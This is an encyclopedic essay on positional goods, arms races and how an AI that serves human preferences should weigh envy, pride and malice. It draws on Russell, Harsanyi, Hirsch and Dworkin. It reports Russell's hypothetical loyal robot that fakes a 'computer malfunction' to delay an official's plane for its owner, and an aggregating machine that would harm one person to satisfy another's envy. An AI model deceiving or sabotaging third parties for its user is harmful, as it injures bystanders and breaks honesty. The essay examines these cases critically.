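# Positional competition and arms races as obstacles to satisfying human preferences through AI

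## What positional goods and arms races are, and why they trouble an AI that serves preferences

A positional good is something whose value to its owner depends on how it compares with what other people have. Examples include rank, an exclusive address, and a degree from a top university. Nobody can move up a ranking unless somebody else moves down, and economists call the loss to the people overtaken a positional externality. Economists and philosophers have written about such goods for more than a century. Positional goods are now also discussed in artificial intelligence, because some researchers want to build machines whose only purpose is to give people what they want, and people want, among other things, to be ahead of one another.

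Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. When friends play poker for money, for example, the money moves between them but the total stays the same. In a negative-sum game, the players' combined gains are smaller than if they had not competed, because the contest uses up resources or creates danger. Poker in a casino that takes a cut of every pot is negative-sum for the players. An arms race is a contest in which each side's build-up gives the other a reason to build up, so costs or dangers rise while relative strength stays much the same. If two states each double their stock of missiles, their relative strength is unchanged, but both are poorer and in more danger.

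### Two students and one place

Suppose two equally able students apply for a single university place, which is worth 100 to either of them. Each can buy coaching for 30. If neither buys it, they have even chances and each can expect 50. If both buy it, they still have even chances, but each has paid 30, so each can expect 20. If only one buys it, that student gets the place and ends with 70, and the other gets 0.

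Each student does better by buying coaching. If the rival doesn't buy it, coaching raises the student's expected result from 50 to 70; if the rival does, it raises the result from 0 to 20. So both buy, and both end with 20 when they could have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both do worse when both compete than if neither did. Neither student has made a mistake, and better reasoning by either one would not change the outcome.

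The example also shows how a contest over a fixed prize becomes negative-sum. Without the fee, the contest is zero-sum. Both students start from 50, and if only one has coaching, that student gains 50 and the other loses 50. With the fee, a lone buyer gains only 20 while the other still loses 50, and if both buy, each loses 30. Coaching cannot increase the students' total, and each course takes 30 from it, so their joint result falls from 100 to 70 if one buys and to 40 if both do. The tutor receives the fees, so the loss to society as a whole is the tutor's hours and the students' evenings, which went into deciding which of two equal candidates gets the place. If the coaching taught each student something worth 30 for its own sake, there would be no loss.

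The students can enter an arms race by buying more courses. Suppose a second course, also priced at 30, would secure the place for a student who bought it alone. That student would end with 40, and the rival, who has already paid for one course, would end with minus 30. The rival therefore does better to buy the second course too. Each student then has an even chance of the place, as before, but ends with minus 10 on average, and together they have spent 120 on a place worth 100.

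In some contests the effort is dangerous as well as costly. Suppose the tutors work from leaked exam papers, and there is a 40% chance that the university finds out if one or both students buy coaching. If it finds out, it withdraws the place, the tutors return their fees, and both students have nothing. A lone buyer can now expect 60% of 70, or 42. If both buy, each can expect 60% of 20, or 12.

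| Expected result for each student | Neither buys coaching | Only one buys it | Both buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching costs 30 | 50 and 50 | 70 for the buyer, 0 for the other | 20 and 20 |
| Coaching also brings a 40% risk of disaster | 50 and 50 | 42 for the buyer, 0 for the other | 12 and 12 |

The danger turns this into what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each player prefers to hold back if the other does and competes only for fear that the other will compete. A student who expects the rival to go without now prefers to go without too, since 50 beats 42, but one who expects the rival to buy still prefers to buy, since 12 beats 0. In this example, holding back is the better choice for a student who thinks it more than 60% likely that the rival will do the same.

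The two versions call for different remedies. A believable promise is enough in the assurance game, because a student who trusts the rival has no reason to cheat. The same promise doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, since a student who believes it can still get 70 by cheating. The size of the risk determines which game the students are in. If the risk of disaster is below about 29%, a student who buys alone still expects more than 50, so the students are back in the prisoner's dilemma and also face a possible disaster.

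### Veblen, Keynes and Hirsch

The idea that people seek wealth for the sake of rank is older than game theory. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American sociologist Thorstein Veblen argued that the motive at the root of ownership is emulation. People get used to each new level of wealth, it stops pleasing them, and they compare themselves with their neighbours again. He called this an "invidious comparison", using the term neutrally for rating people by their worth. Veblen thought industry might one day satisfy a desire for comfort alone, but because people want to outdo one another, no general increase in wealth can satisfy them, however fairly a community shares it. He allowed for other motives, including security and the power that money confers, but ranked emulation first, without measurements to support the ranking.

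Three decades later, the economist John Maynard Keynes made the same point in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) by dividing needs into two kinds. People feel absolute needs whatever their fellows' situation may be, but they feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their fellows. Keynes conceded that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living, but he largely set them aside. He predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that the economic problem might by then be solved, or nearly so, if there were no important wars and no important population growth. This forecast concerned absolute needs. For relative needs, he relied on a change in morals, in which accumulating wealth would lose its social importance.

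The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He divided the economy into a material part, which covers whatever workers can keep producing more efficiently, and a positional part. The positional part covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce, either absolutely or because society makes them so, or that get worse as more people use them. Growth enlarges only the material part. The book's chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity" argues that no amount of growth can satisfy the desires for distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

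Hirsch's argument about education is close to the students' game. As incomes rise, more people can afford to compete for superior jobs, so they spend more on qualifications, and each qualification does less to secure such a job. Hirsch compared this to a crowd, writing that "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." The number of leadership posts and everyone's chances of getting one stay the same, but people have spent more.

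Hirsch also made a forecast, which is less secure than the mechanism. As Claassen (2009) summarises it, growth lets more people compete for socially scarce goods, so the positional share of the economy expands and frustration grows with it. A discussion paper from Norway's statistics office, *Are there social limits to growth?*, disputes the claim that greater wealth leads to more competition for status. Prices also change as a society gets richer, and this may more than offset any tendency for people who already have plenty of ordinary goods to turn to status. On this analysis, theory alone gives no reason to expect more status-seeking in richer societies. Hirsch may still be right about a particular country or period, but showing that requires evidence.

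### Positional by taste and positional by scarcity

People compete over position for two reasons, both of which Claassen finds in Hirsch. Some goods are positional by taste. People want them as a mark of distinction because they are scarce, and envy or pride makes the comparison itself matter to the owner. A luxury watch, for example, would lose its charm if everybody wore one. Other goods are positional by scarcity, because there is not enough to go round and one person's use gets in the way of another's. Examples include space on a crowded road, a house near the centre of town, the last place at a university, and the lead in a market with room for only one leader.

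One can tell them apart by asking whether the person would still mind the rival's success if he lost nothing by it. The two students would not. If the university opened a second place, both would be delighted and neither would buy coaching. But a man who wants the largest house in the street would be no happier with a bigger house if his neighbour got a bigger one too.

The distinction matters for any proposal to deal with the problem by treating some preferences as unworthy. Even if the students felt no envy or pride, each would still buy the coaching.

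Most real goods are only partly positional. Leadership is scarce partly because of people's tastes. A team could split the leader's tasks among several people, but the post would then lose some of its appeal, which comes from the fact that only one person can hold it. In *Note Biografiche*, a page of recollections about his father Fred, Donald Hirsch looked back on the theory after 25 years and concluded that education is neither a zero-sum game nor a purely positional good if a broadly educated workforce makes everyone more productive. He thought its positional side might still be growing. Employers use qualifications as a filter, even beyond the point where a qualification gives real information about who can do the job.

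Donald Hirsch's account of working households in London is a good example of competitive pressure that involves little envy. As more women took jobs, households with two earners bid against one another for well-placed houses, road space and the services of cleaners and nannies. Once most women were working, he wrote, an individual woman had no choice but to work just to meet basic material aspirations. A household in that position may not care how it ranks, but it still has to outbid others to live near a job.

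### Whether positional competition is zero-sum

Many writers call positional competition zero-sum, as Hirsch did: "what winners win, losers lose". The philosopher Yvette Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, thinks that writers kept this label after the definition it suited had changed. For Hirsch, a positional good was in fixed supply, and a person's access to it depended on their income relative to other people's. If A gets the beachfront house, B does not, so A's gain and B's loss sum to zero. In 2006 the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift popularised a broader definition, on which a good is positional if its value to its owner depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. A master's degree is positional in this sense but not in Hirsch's, because universities can always award more degrees.

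When people compete for a positional good, the winner's gain need not equal the loser's loss. In Drissen's example, Ana and Ben both stand for the leadership of a political party. Ana has dreamed of it all her life and Ben is lukewarm, so her gain from winning is larger than his loss from losing. Gains and losses can also differ when value is measured by what a good gives access to, rather than by how people feel about it. If many rich families buy somewhat bigger houses, each gains a little standing, but the resulting rise in local prices may drive poor families out of the neighbourhood, so that the losses exceed the gains.

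Drissen proposes to call positional competition "win-lose" rather than "zero-sum", because one party gains and another loses, but not necessarily by the same amount. A gain of 5 may go with a loss of 1 or of 10. A defender of the old label can answer that the total amount of status is fixed, so one person's gain in status exactly equals another's loss. Drissen grants that this may be true of status in the abstract, but people hold status through things like a house, a job or a car, which also affect the people around them in other ways.

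This is a practical question for any government or machine that adds up people's interests. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total good they produce, would have to be indifferent to every truly zero-sum contest, because the total never changes. But if gains and losses can differ in size, a utilitarian has to measure them, and so does anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off. Drissen supposes that losses to the worse off count double. A contest in which a rich person gains 5 and a poor person loses 5 is then always objectionable, but it may be acceptable if the poor person loses only 1. Some contests also benefit bystanders. Competition for surgeons' jobs, for example, may well give patients better surgeons.

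Drissen argues persuasively that the values rarely cancel, but "win-lose" is also inexact. She says that in such competitions no change can make one person better off without making another worse off. That is true of the place the students want, but not of the coaching they buy to get it. Two coached students at 20 each would both gain if they gave up coaching and went back to 50. "Negative-sum" is more exact once the effort is counted, and it identifies the part of the problem that could in principle be fixed without taking anything from anyone.

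### Machines that serve preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), made the best-known proposal for machines that serve human preferences. He objects to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. People cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine may wreck whatever they left out. He offers three principles in its place:

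1. The machine has no aim of its own except to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. It is uncertain at the start what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them, in the end, from human behaviour.

The uncertainty is meant to provide safety, because a machine that might be wrong about what people want has a reason to ask, to accept correction and to let them switch it off. Russell uses "preferences" very broadly. If someone could watch two films, each showing a whole future life in detail, and say which life they would rather lead, that choice would express a preference in his sense. The first principle therefore covers a wish to live in a bigger house than one's brother-in-law and a student's wish for the last university place.

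Producing plenty of everything with capable machines would not make the problem go away. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a living standard now at the 88th percentile in the United States, which would take almost a tenfold increase in world output. Everybody could then own what such a household owns today, but they could not all be richer than 87% of their neighbours. Russell also expects land and human attention, which are both scarce in Hirsch's sense, to become relatively more expensive as other things get cheaper. The same essay lists relative preferences and positional goods among the open research problems for his approach.

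In an example from Russell's book, a badly paid official takes bribes so that his children can go to university. Russell writes that a machine watching him will learn that he badly wants his children to be educated and successful, rather than learning to take bribes itself. It will then look for ways to help him that do not lower anyone else's well-being. There may be plenty of ways to help the children get an education, but if success means getting one of a limited number of places or posts, there may be no way to help without making another family's child miss out.

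Competition also makes behaviour a less reliable guide to preferences. The two students both pay for coaching, though each would prefer that neither did. A machine that watched them might wrongly conclude that they like coaching. What people do in a contest shows what they want given what their rivals are doing. A good enough machine could work this out, and Russell asks for inference of that general kind when he says that machines must infer people's underlying preferences from their imperfect choices. But this knowledge is of little use to a machine that acts for only one of the students.

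Russell calls such a machine a loyal AI. His example is Robbie, a robot that serves only its owner, Harriet. When her anniversary dinner clashes with an appointment with the secretary-general, Robbie arranges a "computer malfunction" that delays the secretary-general's plane. Laws might prevent this, though Russell doubts they would stop a clever machine with an unscrupulous owner. Laws would do less about strictly legal conduct, such as cutting in line at the supermarket whenever possible, which becomes intolerable when millions of machines do it.

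The coaching case is harder still, because there is nothing shabby about coaching. If each student has a loyal assistant, both assistants will recommend it, since it is worth 20 more to each student than going without, whatever the other does. Both students follow the advice, and each ends with 20 instead of the 50 they would have had if neither had been coached, even though neither assistant misread its client or broke a rule.

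The alternative is to build machines that serve everyone together. A single machine that added up both students' results would choose no coaching, because the total would then be 100 rather than 70 or 40, and it could draw lots for the place. Adding up results therefore finds the better outcome when the good is positional because it is scarce and the two people are alike. But the machine would have to turn down a student who asked for help, and few students would pay for a machine that did.

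When people enjoy doing better than others, someone must also decide how much weight the machine gives to competitive preferences. Suppose one of the students would enjoy seeing the other shut out, and the pleasure is worth 20 to her. If the machine counts the pleasure, giving her the place produces 120 and giving it to her rival produces 100, so that pleasure wins her the place. If the machine leaves the pleasure out, the two are tied again, but someone has decided that one of her preferences does not matter, in a system whose only purpose was to realise preferences. Russell shows with a short formula that envy and pride work in such a sum much as sadism does. He is tempted to give them little weight, but is wary of what that might do to people's self-esteem.

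The companies and countries that would build these machines are in a similar contest. Russell gives the example of self-driving cars, where the first manufacturer to release a fully autonomous vehicle gains a large market advantage. That advantage then grows, because more cars on the road bring in more data for improving the system. A ride-hailing firm whose rival got there first might quickly go out of business. According to Russell, this led to a race in which companies put impressive demonstrations and early release ahead of careful engineering. He thinks national governments are under the same pressure.

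In Russell's view, human-level AI is not a zero-sum prize, since nobody loses anything by sharing it. But he calls competing to reach it first, without having solved the problem of control, a negative-sum game in which everyone's payoff is minus infinity. Taken literally, an infinite loss outweighs any prize, however unlikely the loss is, so no company that believed in it would start such a race. Companies that consider the possible loss finite are closer to the two students, with neglect of safety work taking the place of coaching. Neglecting safety gives a company a lead over its rival but puts both at risk. A developer that thinks the risk is small will cut corners whatever its rivals do, while one that thinks it is large would rather hold back, provided it can trust the others to do the same.

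## The view that an AI should count every preference as it stands

The simplest view is that a machine should give competitive preferences the same weight as any others. The machine would find out what each person wants and how strongly, add everything up, and do whatever produced the largest total. A wish for a warmer house than the neighbour's would count as much as an equally strong wish for a warm house.

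Few writers defend this view without qualification, but much AI research comes close to it by default. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on making AI systems act on human values and found that most never define values and use preferences instead. The sample may overstate how common this is, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works, most of which are about training AI systems on human feedback.

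### Preference autonomy

The economist Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, gave the view its guiding principle, which he called preference autonomy: in deciding what is good or bad for a person, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". He opposed older utilitarians, who measured a person's good by pleasure, and the philosopher G. E. Moore, who measured it by valuable states of mind, such as those people have in friendship or when looking at art. Harsanyi replied that people also want other things for their own sake, such as a good job or winning a game. The second of these is a competitive aim, since one person can win only if another loses.

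Harsanyi included only true preferences in his sum, meaning those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a clear head. He distinguished these from manifest preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes or strong emotion. A student's wish for a coaching course that doesn't work would be excluded, but her wish to beat her rival would count if it survived reflection, as it might well do. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, recalls David Hume's point that full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including harming others.

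Counting every preference as it stands matters more when a machine adds up the preferences, because whoever decides which ones count has power over everyone whose preferences don't. Russell says that AI researchers should not decide what people ought to want. He also points out that the sum can include people's moral views. If some people dislike severe inequality enough to accept a smaller total, that dislike is one of their preferences, and the machine can act on it even if its designers are not egalitarians.

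### Harsanyi's theorem

The principle says whose judgement to use but not how to combine the judgements of many people. Harsanyi had already given an answer in a theorem, which he published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). It has three conditions:

1. Each person's preferences are consistent, including their preferences between gambles. Numbers called utilities can then represent them, and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.
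2. Whoever chooses on everyone's behalf, whether a government or a machine, has preferences that are consistent in the same way.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two options, the chooser is indifferent too.

If all three hold, the chooser must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ

By the third condition, the chooser's score for an outcome depends only on people's utilities. A consistent person values a coin toss between two outcomes at the midpoint of their utilities, and the chooser must do the same with its own score. The score must therefore be a weighted sum of people's utilities, because only weighted sums always reach their midpoint when each person's utility does. A chooser that looked only at the worst-off person would fail this test. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0, each expects 0.5 beforehand,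 but the worst-off person is certain to end with 0.

The third condition is stronger in the 1977 version, where the chooser must prefer an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. This makes every weight positive. Harsanyi then adds a fourth condition, that the chooser treats people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal.

These conditions don't depend on what people's preferences are about, so the theorem covers envy as well as hunger. Harsanyi excluded envy and malice from the sum, but he needed a separate argument to do so. AI researchers now use the theorem to justify adding up what users want. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, relies on it in proposing that developers train language models towards the average of their users' utilities.

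Russell points out that Harsanyi also assumed, without saying so, that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the world. This matters for contests because rivals often disagree about who will win. Suppose each of the two students from the earlier example is 90% sure of getting the place if both buy coaching. Each then expects 90 minus the fee of 30, or 60, which is better than the 50 each could expect from drawing lots. Both students want the contest, and a machine that deferred to them would let it go ahead, though they can only end with 40 between them. Counting only what Harsanyi calls true preferences avoids this problem, since two well-informed students could not both be 90% sure, but the machine then has to overrule something both of them want.

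### What the sum does to a wasteful contest

The view is attractive in practice mainly because a machine that maximised total preference satisfaction would call off the two students' coaching contest, while their own assistants would not. This is true even when the competitors are envious as well as self-interested.

Russell gives a formula for such people. Let w_A and w_B stand for the intrinsic well-being of Alice and Bob, meaning how well each one's own life goes, apart from any comparison with or concern for others. Let C, E and P measure Alice's caring, envy and pride. Her utility is then:

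U_A = w_A + C·w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B) = (1 + E + P)w_A + (C − E − P)w_B

In Russell's formula, envy and pride raise the weight Alice puts on her own well-being and lower the weight she puts on Bob's. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified, partly because people usually envy what they can see, such as a neighbour's car, and overlook the long hours that paid for it.

Russell's note stops at Alice, and the calculations from here on are not his. Suppose neither person cares about the other, so that C is 0, and write k for envy and pride together. Alice's utility is (1 + k_A)w_A − k_A·w_B, and Bob's is (1 + k_B)w_B − k_B·w_A. Adding them gives:

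U_A + U_B = (1 + k_A − k_B)w_A + (1 + k_B − k_A)w_B

If the two are equally envious, their envy cancels out and the machine adds up their well-being. If k is 0.5 for both, Alice would give up as much as 13.3 units of her own well-being to take 10 from Bob, even though this would leave her worse off in everything but rank. The machine would refuse to help, because moving the 10 units doesn't change the total and whatever she gives up reduces it.

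The two weights also add up to 2, however envious either person is. A cost that falls equally on both therefore always lowers the total by twice the amount each bears, so no amount of envy would make the machine let both students pay for coaching.

### When one person is more envious

The machine must still decide who gets the place, and unequal envy affects that decision. If Alice has a k of 0.5 and Bob has none, the weights are 1.5 on Alice and 0.5 on Bob. The place is worth 100 to either of them, so giving it to Alice produces 150 and giving it to Bob produces 50. Alice gets it because losing would bother her more than it would bother Bob, partly because she would envy his success.

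If Alice's k is 1.5, the weights are 2.5 and −0.5. The machine can now raise the total by harming Bob, even when Alice gets nothing from it except satisfaction. Taking 10 units from him lowers his satisfaction by 10 and raises hers by 15, so the total rises by 5. Harming one person raises the total whenever the other person's k is higher by more than 1.

Generosity has the opposite effect. In Russell's example, Bob cares about Alice but she doesn't care about him, so a machine that maximises the sum typically leaves Bob with less well-being than her. Russell answers the charge of unfairness by noting that Bob, as the formula describes him, would refuse a transfer back because he would rather Alice had it. This answer fails when the machine favours Alice for her envy, because Bob has not agreed to anything and would gladly take his share back.

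### How the answer depends on the scale

These weights depend on an assumption about how to compare Alice's utility with Bob's. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem have no natural unit. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would not change her choices, but it would give her ten times as much influence on the sum. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only once someone has fixed a common scale.

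One way to count every preference as it stands is to score everyone's preferences on the same range. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive two rules of this type from axioms. In both, each person's worst alternative scores 0 and their best scores 1, and the chooser adds up each alternative's scores across people. One rule sets the ends of the scale using only the alternatives now available, while the other uses every alternative that could conceivably be available.

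Suppose Alice's and Bob's well-being can each vary from 0 to 1 independently of the other's. Alice's utility is highest, at 1 + k_A, when she has everything and Bob has nothing, and lowest, at −k_A, when it is the other way round. Its range is therefore 1 + 2k_A. If the machine divides each person's utility by its own range before adding, the weight on Alice's well-being comes to

1 − k_A/(1 + 2k_A) − k_B/(1 + 2k_B)

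and the weight on Bob's is exactly the same. The weights are also always positive, since each fraction is less than a half. The machine then ranks outcomes just as it would if it ignored envy altogether.

| Alice's k | Bob's k | Weights on Alice and Bob, unscaled | Weights on Alice and Bob, scaled by range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
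| 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 and −0.5 | 0.625 and 0.625 |

So a technical choice about units determines whether envy pays, and a designer could make it without thinking about envy at all.

But scaling doesn't always remove the advantage. Suppose the machine has only three options: a split that gives Alice 1 and Bob 0.4, a split that gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 1, and a breakdown that gives both 0. If neither is envious, the split that favours Bob has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.4. If Alice has a k of 1, that split is worth no more to her than the breakdown, so it scores 0 on her scale. The split that favours her then has the higher total, 1.4 to 1. Alice gets the larger share because she is envious, even though her utility has the same range as Bob's.

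The choice of alternatives can matter even more than this. Peitler and Schlag discuss a choice between giving four children 1,001 toys each while a fifth child dies, and giving the four 1,000 toys each and curing the fifth. If the scale covers only these two options, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four, and letting the fifth child die wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also covers conceivable outcomes in which each of the others dies, the extra toy is worth almost nothing, and the cure wins by nearly 5 to 4.

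### Whether anyone can compare utilities

Some economists have denied that any scale could be right. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another and no one could discover it. Harsanyi thought this no more troubling than the possibility that other people are robots. He argued that, after allowing for differences in taste, education and circumstances, it is arbitrary to suppose that two people who behave alike differ in some further, hidden way. Philosophical doubts also don't excuse people from making such comparisons. Someone with one nut left at the end of a trip must still decide which member of the family needs it most.

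Russell is also fairly optimistic. He suspects that people's scales differ, but usually not by very large factors, and that machines could learn about the differences from behaviour and perhaps from neuroscience.

These replies are persuasive for pain and hunger, where people react in much the same way, but they help less with envy. Alice and Bob visibly behave differently, but nobody can observe whether Alice's envy adds to the total amount she feels or whether she spreads the same amount over more things, including Bob's house. The unscaled sum assumes that envy adds to her total, while scaling by range assumes that her total stays the same. Harsanyi's argument against hidden differences doesn't show which assumption is right.

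### The incentive to exaggerate

If the machine uses the unscaled sum, people have a reason to claim more envy than they feel. Alice can raise her weight from 1 to 1.5 by claiming a k of 0.5. Bob can restore equality by claiming the same, but then each gains by claiming a little more than the other, which leads to an arms race in claims of envy. Scaling by range removes the incentive when well-being varies independently, but in the example with three options, a contented Alice would get the larger share by pretending to be envious.

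In social choice theory, the study of rules for turning individual preferences into collective decisions, a rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages stakeholders' preferences and mentions strategy-proof rules as an alternative. Adopting a strategy-proof rule would usually mean no longer simply adding preferences up.

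Russell's machines would learn from behaviour rather than from what people say, which makes lying harder. To convince such a machine that she is envious, Alice would have to act enviously, for instance by paying more to take something from Bob than it is worth to her. Acting this way is itself wasteful, and she would be doing it because of the machine.

### Nobody would buy an impartial machine

The calculations so far assume one machine that serves both Alice and Bob. Russell explains why such a machine might never exist. In his example, Harriet comes home hungry and asks her robot, Robbie, to make dinner. Robbie tells her that people in Somalia need help more urgently, and leaves. Nobody would buy a robot like that, so nobody would build one. Russell suggests that Robbie will need some loyalty to Harriet, or that society will have to pay her for the use of him. Either arrangement departs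 from giving everyone's preferences equal weight, and a loyal Robbie would again help Harriet beat her neighbours.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that building an impartial planner would go against the incentives of every company with a realistic chance of doing so, since even companies with a social mission must raise capital and obey their own governments. The paper adds that the calculation would be intractable, because the planner would have to infer everyone's preferences and coordinate the world's production. It also argues that such a powerful machine might end up serving its creators.

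These are strong reasons not to expect one machine to run everything, but they don't show that the sum is the wrong standard. Harsanyi was a rule utilitarian. He held that the right rule is the one that would produce the most utility if everybody followed it, and he did not want people to maximise the sum act by act. Someone could likewise use the sum to choose the rules under which many loyal assistants operate.

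Today's chatbots do not maximise the sum either. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for each alternative ranked below it. The result reflects the order of people's preferences but not their strength. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) surveys results showing that current methods can violate basic requirements for combining preferences.

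*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proposes to fix this with training methods that maximise the sum subject to limits on how much harm any person or group may suffer. It tests them on real human preferences, including some about kidney allocation. Such a limit would protect Bob when his weight is negative. It would also be an exception to counting every preference as it stands, because Alice's wish to see him suffer has no effect beyond the limit.

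### Objections to aggregate preferences as a target

Even if an AI added up preferences perfectly, the total might be the wrong thing to maximise. Gabriel objects that some preferences concern how other people live, such as their sexuality or private behaviour, and that counting these automatically could restrict those people's freedom. Other preferences are malicious. He also cites Amartya Sen's observation that people adapt to misfortune, so that those with few opportunities learn to want less. Adding preferences without rescaling them makes this problem worse for positional goods. Someone who has come to accept a low rank feels little envy, so the machine gives her less weight than a rival who resents every slight. Harsanyi could answer that her true preferences are more demanding than the ones she shows, but the machine would then have to guess what she would want if she had lived a different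 life.

Gabriel's other objections are to adding preferences together. Maximising a total ignores how it is distributed, which is a serious fault in a machine that hands out scarce places. Russell replies that the sum includes people's dislike of inequality, but this protects the worse off only as far as other people care about them. Gabriel also notes that people's preferences are often inconsistent, so Harsanyi's first condition fails.

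Finally, he cites the impossibility theorems that began with the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no rule for combining people's rankings can meet a short list of mild conditions. This objection is weaker, because Harsanyi's sum uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. Peitler and Schlag show that relaxing either of two of Arrow's restrictions on what the chooser may consider yields a definite rule. It is still difficult to choose a scale for measuring the strength of preferences.

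Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether the preferences people report are the right kind to add up. They distinguish preferences about one's own welfare from judgements about what would be best overall, including morally and socially, and they think Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to the first kind. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories for them. Those answers are evidence of what users would enjoy, but not of whether the model should write such stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather align each AI system with norms negotiated by the people it affects, and Gabriel likewise looks for principles that people with different values could accept as fair.

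The same distinction applies to contests. If a developer asks a student whether she would like an assistant that helps her get ahead, she will probably say yes, but she may say no if asked whether every applicant should have one. Both answers are sincere. A developer who added up everybody's answers to the first question would build something that most applicants might vote against.

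## The view that envy, pride and malice should carry no weight

A machine could avoid rewarding Alice for her envy by removing the envy before it adds up people's preferences. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" in an essay of that name. Such a machine would still try to give people what they want for themselves, including things only one of them can have, but would ignore any satisfaction they took in someone else's loss.

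### Harsanyi's exclusion

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up preferences, but in his 1977 essay he excluded "all clearly antisocial preferences", such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. This goes further than his distinction between manifest and true preferences, because he would exclude a man's wish to see his neighbour ruined even if it survived full information and careful reasoning.

He takes goodwill and human sympathy to be the reason for counting anyone's preferences at all. He argues that goodwill towards one person cannot create a duty to help that person hurt somebody else out of malice. The malicious man remains a member of the moral community, so his hunger still counts, but the hostile part of his personality does not.

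One could object that sympathy with a sadist includes wanting him to be happy. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) sets out two defences of counting even malicious pleasures and desires. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart held that no pleasure is bad in itself, and that people recoil from sadists because sadists do harm, which the utilitarian sum already includes. R. M. Hare, another utilitarian, complained that critics rely on fantastic cases. He accepted that a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews ought to prevail if it were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, but thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had so strong a desire.

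Chang replies that numbers matter as well as intensity. With enough persecutors per victim, the sum favours persecution, however weak each persecutor's desire and however great each victim's suffering. He adds that ordinary cases are troubling too, because the satisfaction of prejudiced people could tip a close decision about segregation or immigration.

The same argument also applies against giving malice a low weight instead of none, because with any weight above zero, enough people who enjoyed Bob's loss could together outweigh it. If Alice's envy and pride add up to 1.5, she gains 15 when Bob loses 10. A machine that gave her pleasure a tenth of its full weight would count her gain as 1.5, so seven neighbours who felt as she does would together outweigh Bob's loss.

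But a weight of zero can conflict with Harsanyi's own condition that the chooser should prefer whatever somebody prefers and nobody opposes. Suppose Alice and Bob hate each other so much that each puts a weight of 1 on their own well-being and minus 2 on the other's. An injury that lowers the well-being of each by 10 then leaves each 10 more satisfied overall. Both want it, but a laundering machine would refuse. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell raise this kind of objection against every standard that depends on anything besides the satisfaction of preferences. Chang answers that a theory can put unanimity first and apply its other principles only where people's preferences conflict. The machine would then let Alice and Bob injure each other, but it would never help either of them do so against the other's will.

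Envy and pride are less troublesome here than hatred. In Russell's formula, a person who is envious but not malicious always puts more weight on their own well-being than on lowering the other person's, so two such people would never both prefer an injury that lowered their well-being equally.

### Personal and external preferences

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and external preferences, which are for how goods and opportunities go to others. He thought utilitarians should count only the personal ones. His example is a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, which is a personal preference, or because he despises black people, which is an external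 one.

Dworkin's test depends only on what a preference is about, so it excludes affection as well as moral disapproval of other people's sex lives. His reason is that utilitarianism is appealing because it treats everyone's wishes equally. If external preferences count, a person's chances depend partly on how much other people like or respect him, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. Suppose two students compete for a place worth 100 to either of them, and one has thirty friends who would each get 2 units of pleasure from her success. If the machine counts the friends' pleasure, she wins by 160 to 100.

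H. L. A. Hart, also a legal philosopher, objected that leaving these wishes out is undercounting, because each friend has one set of wishes and the machine would be ignoring part of it. Chang agrees that the phrase "double counting" begs the question, since it persuades only people who already think external preferences shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument.

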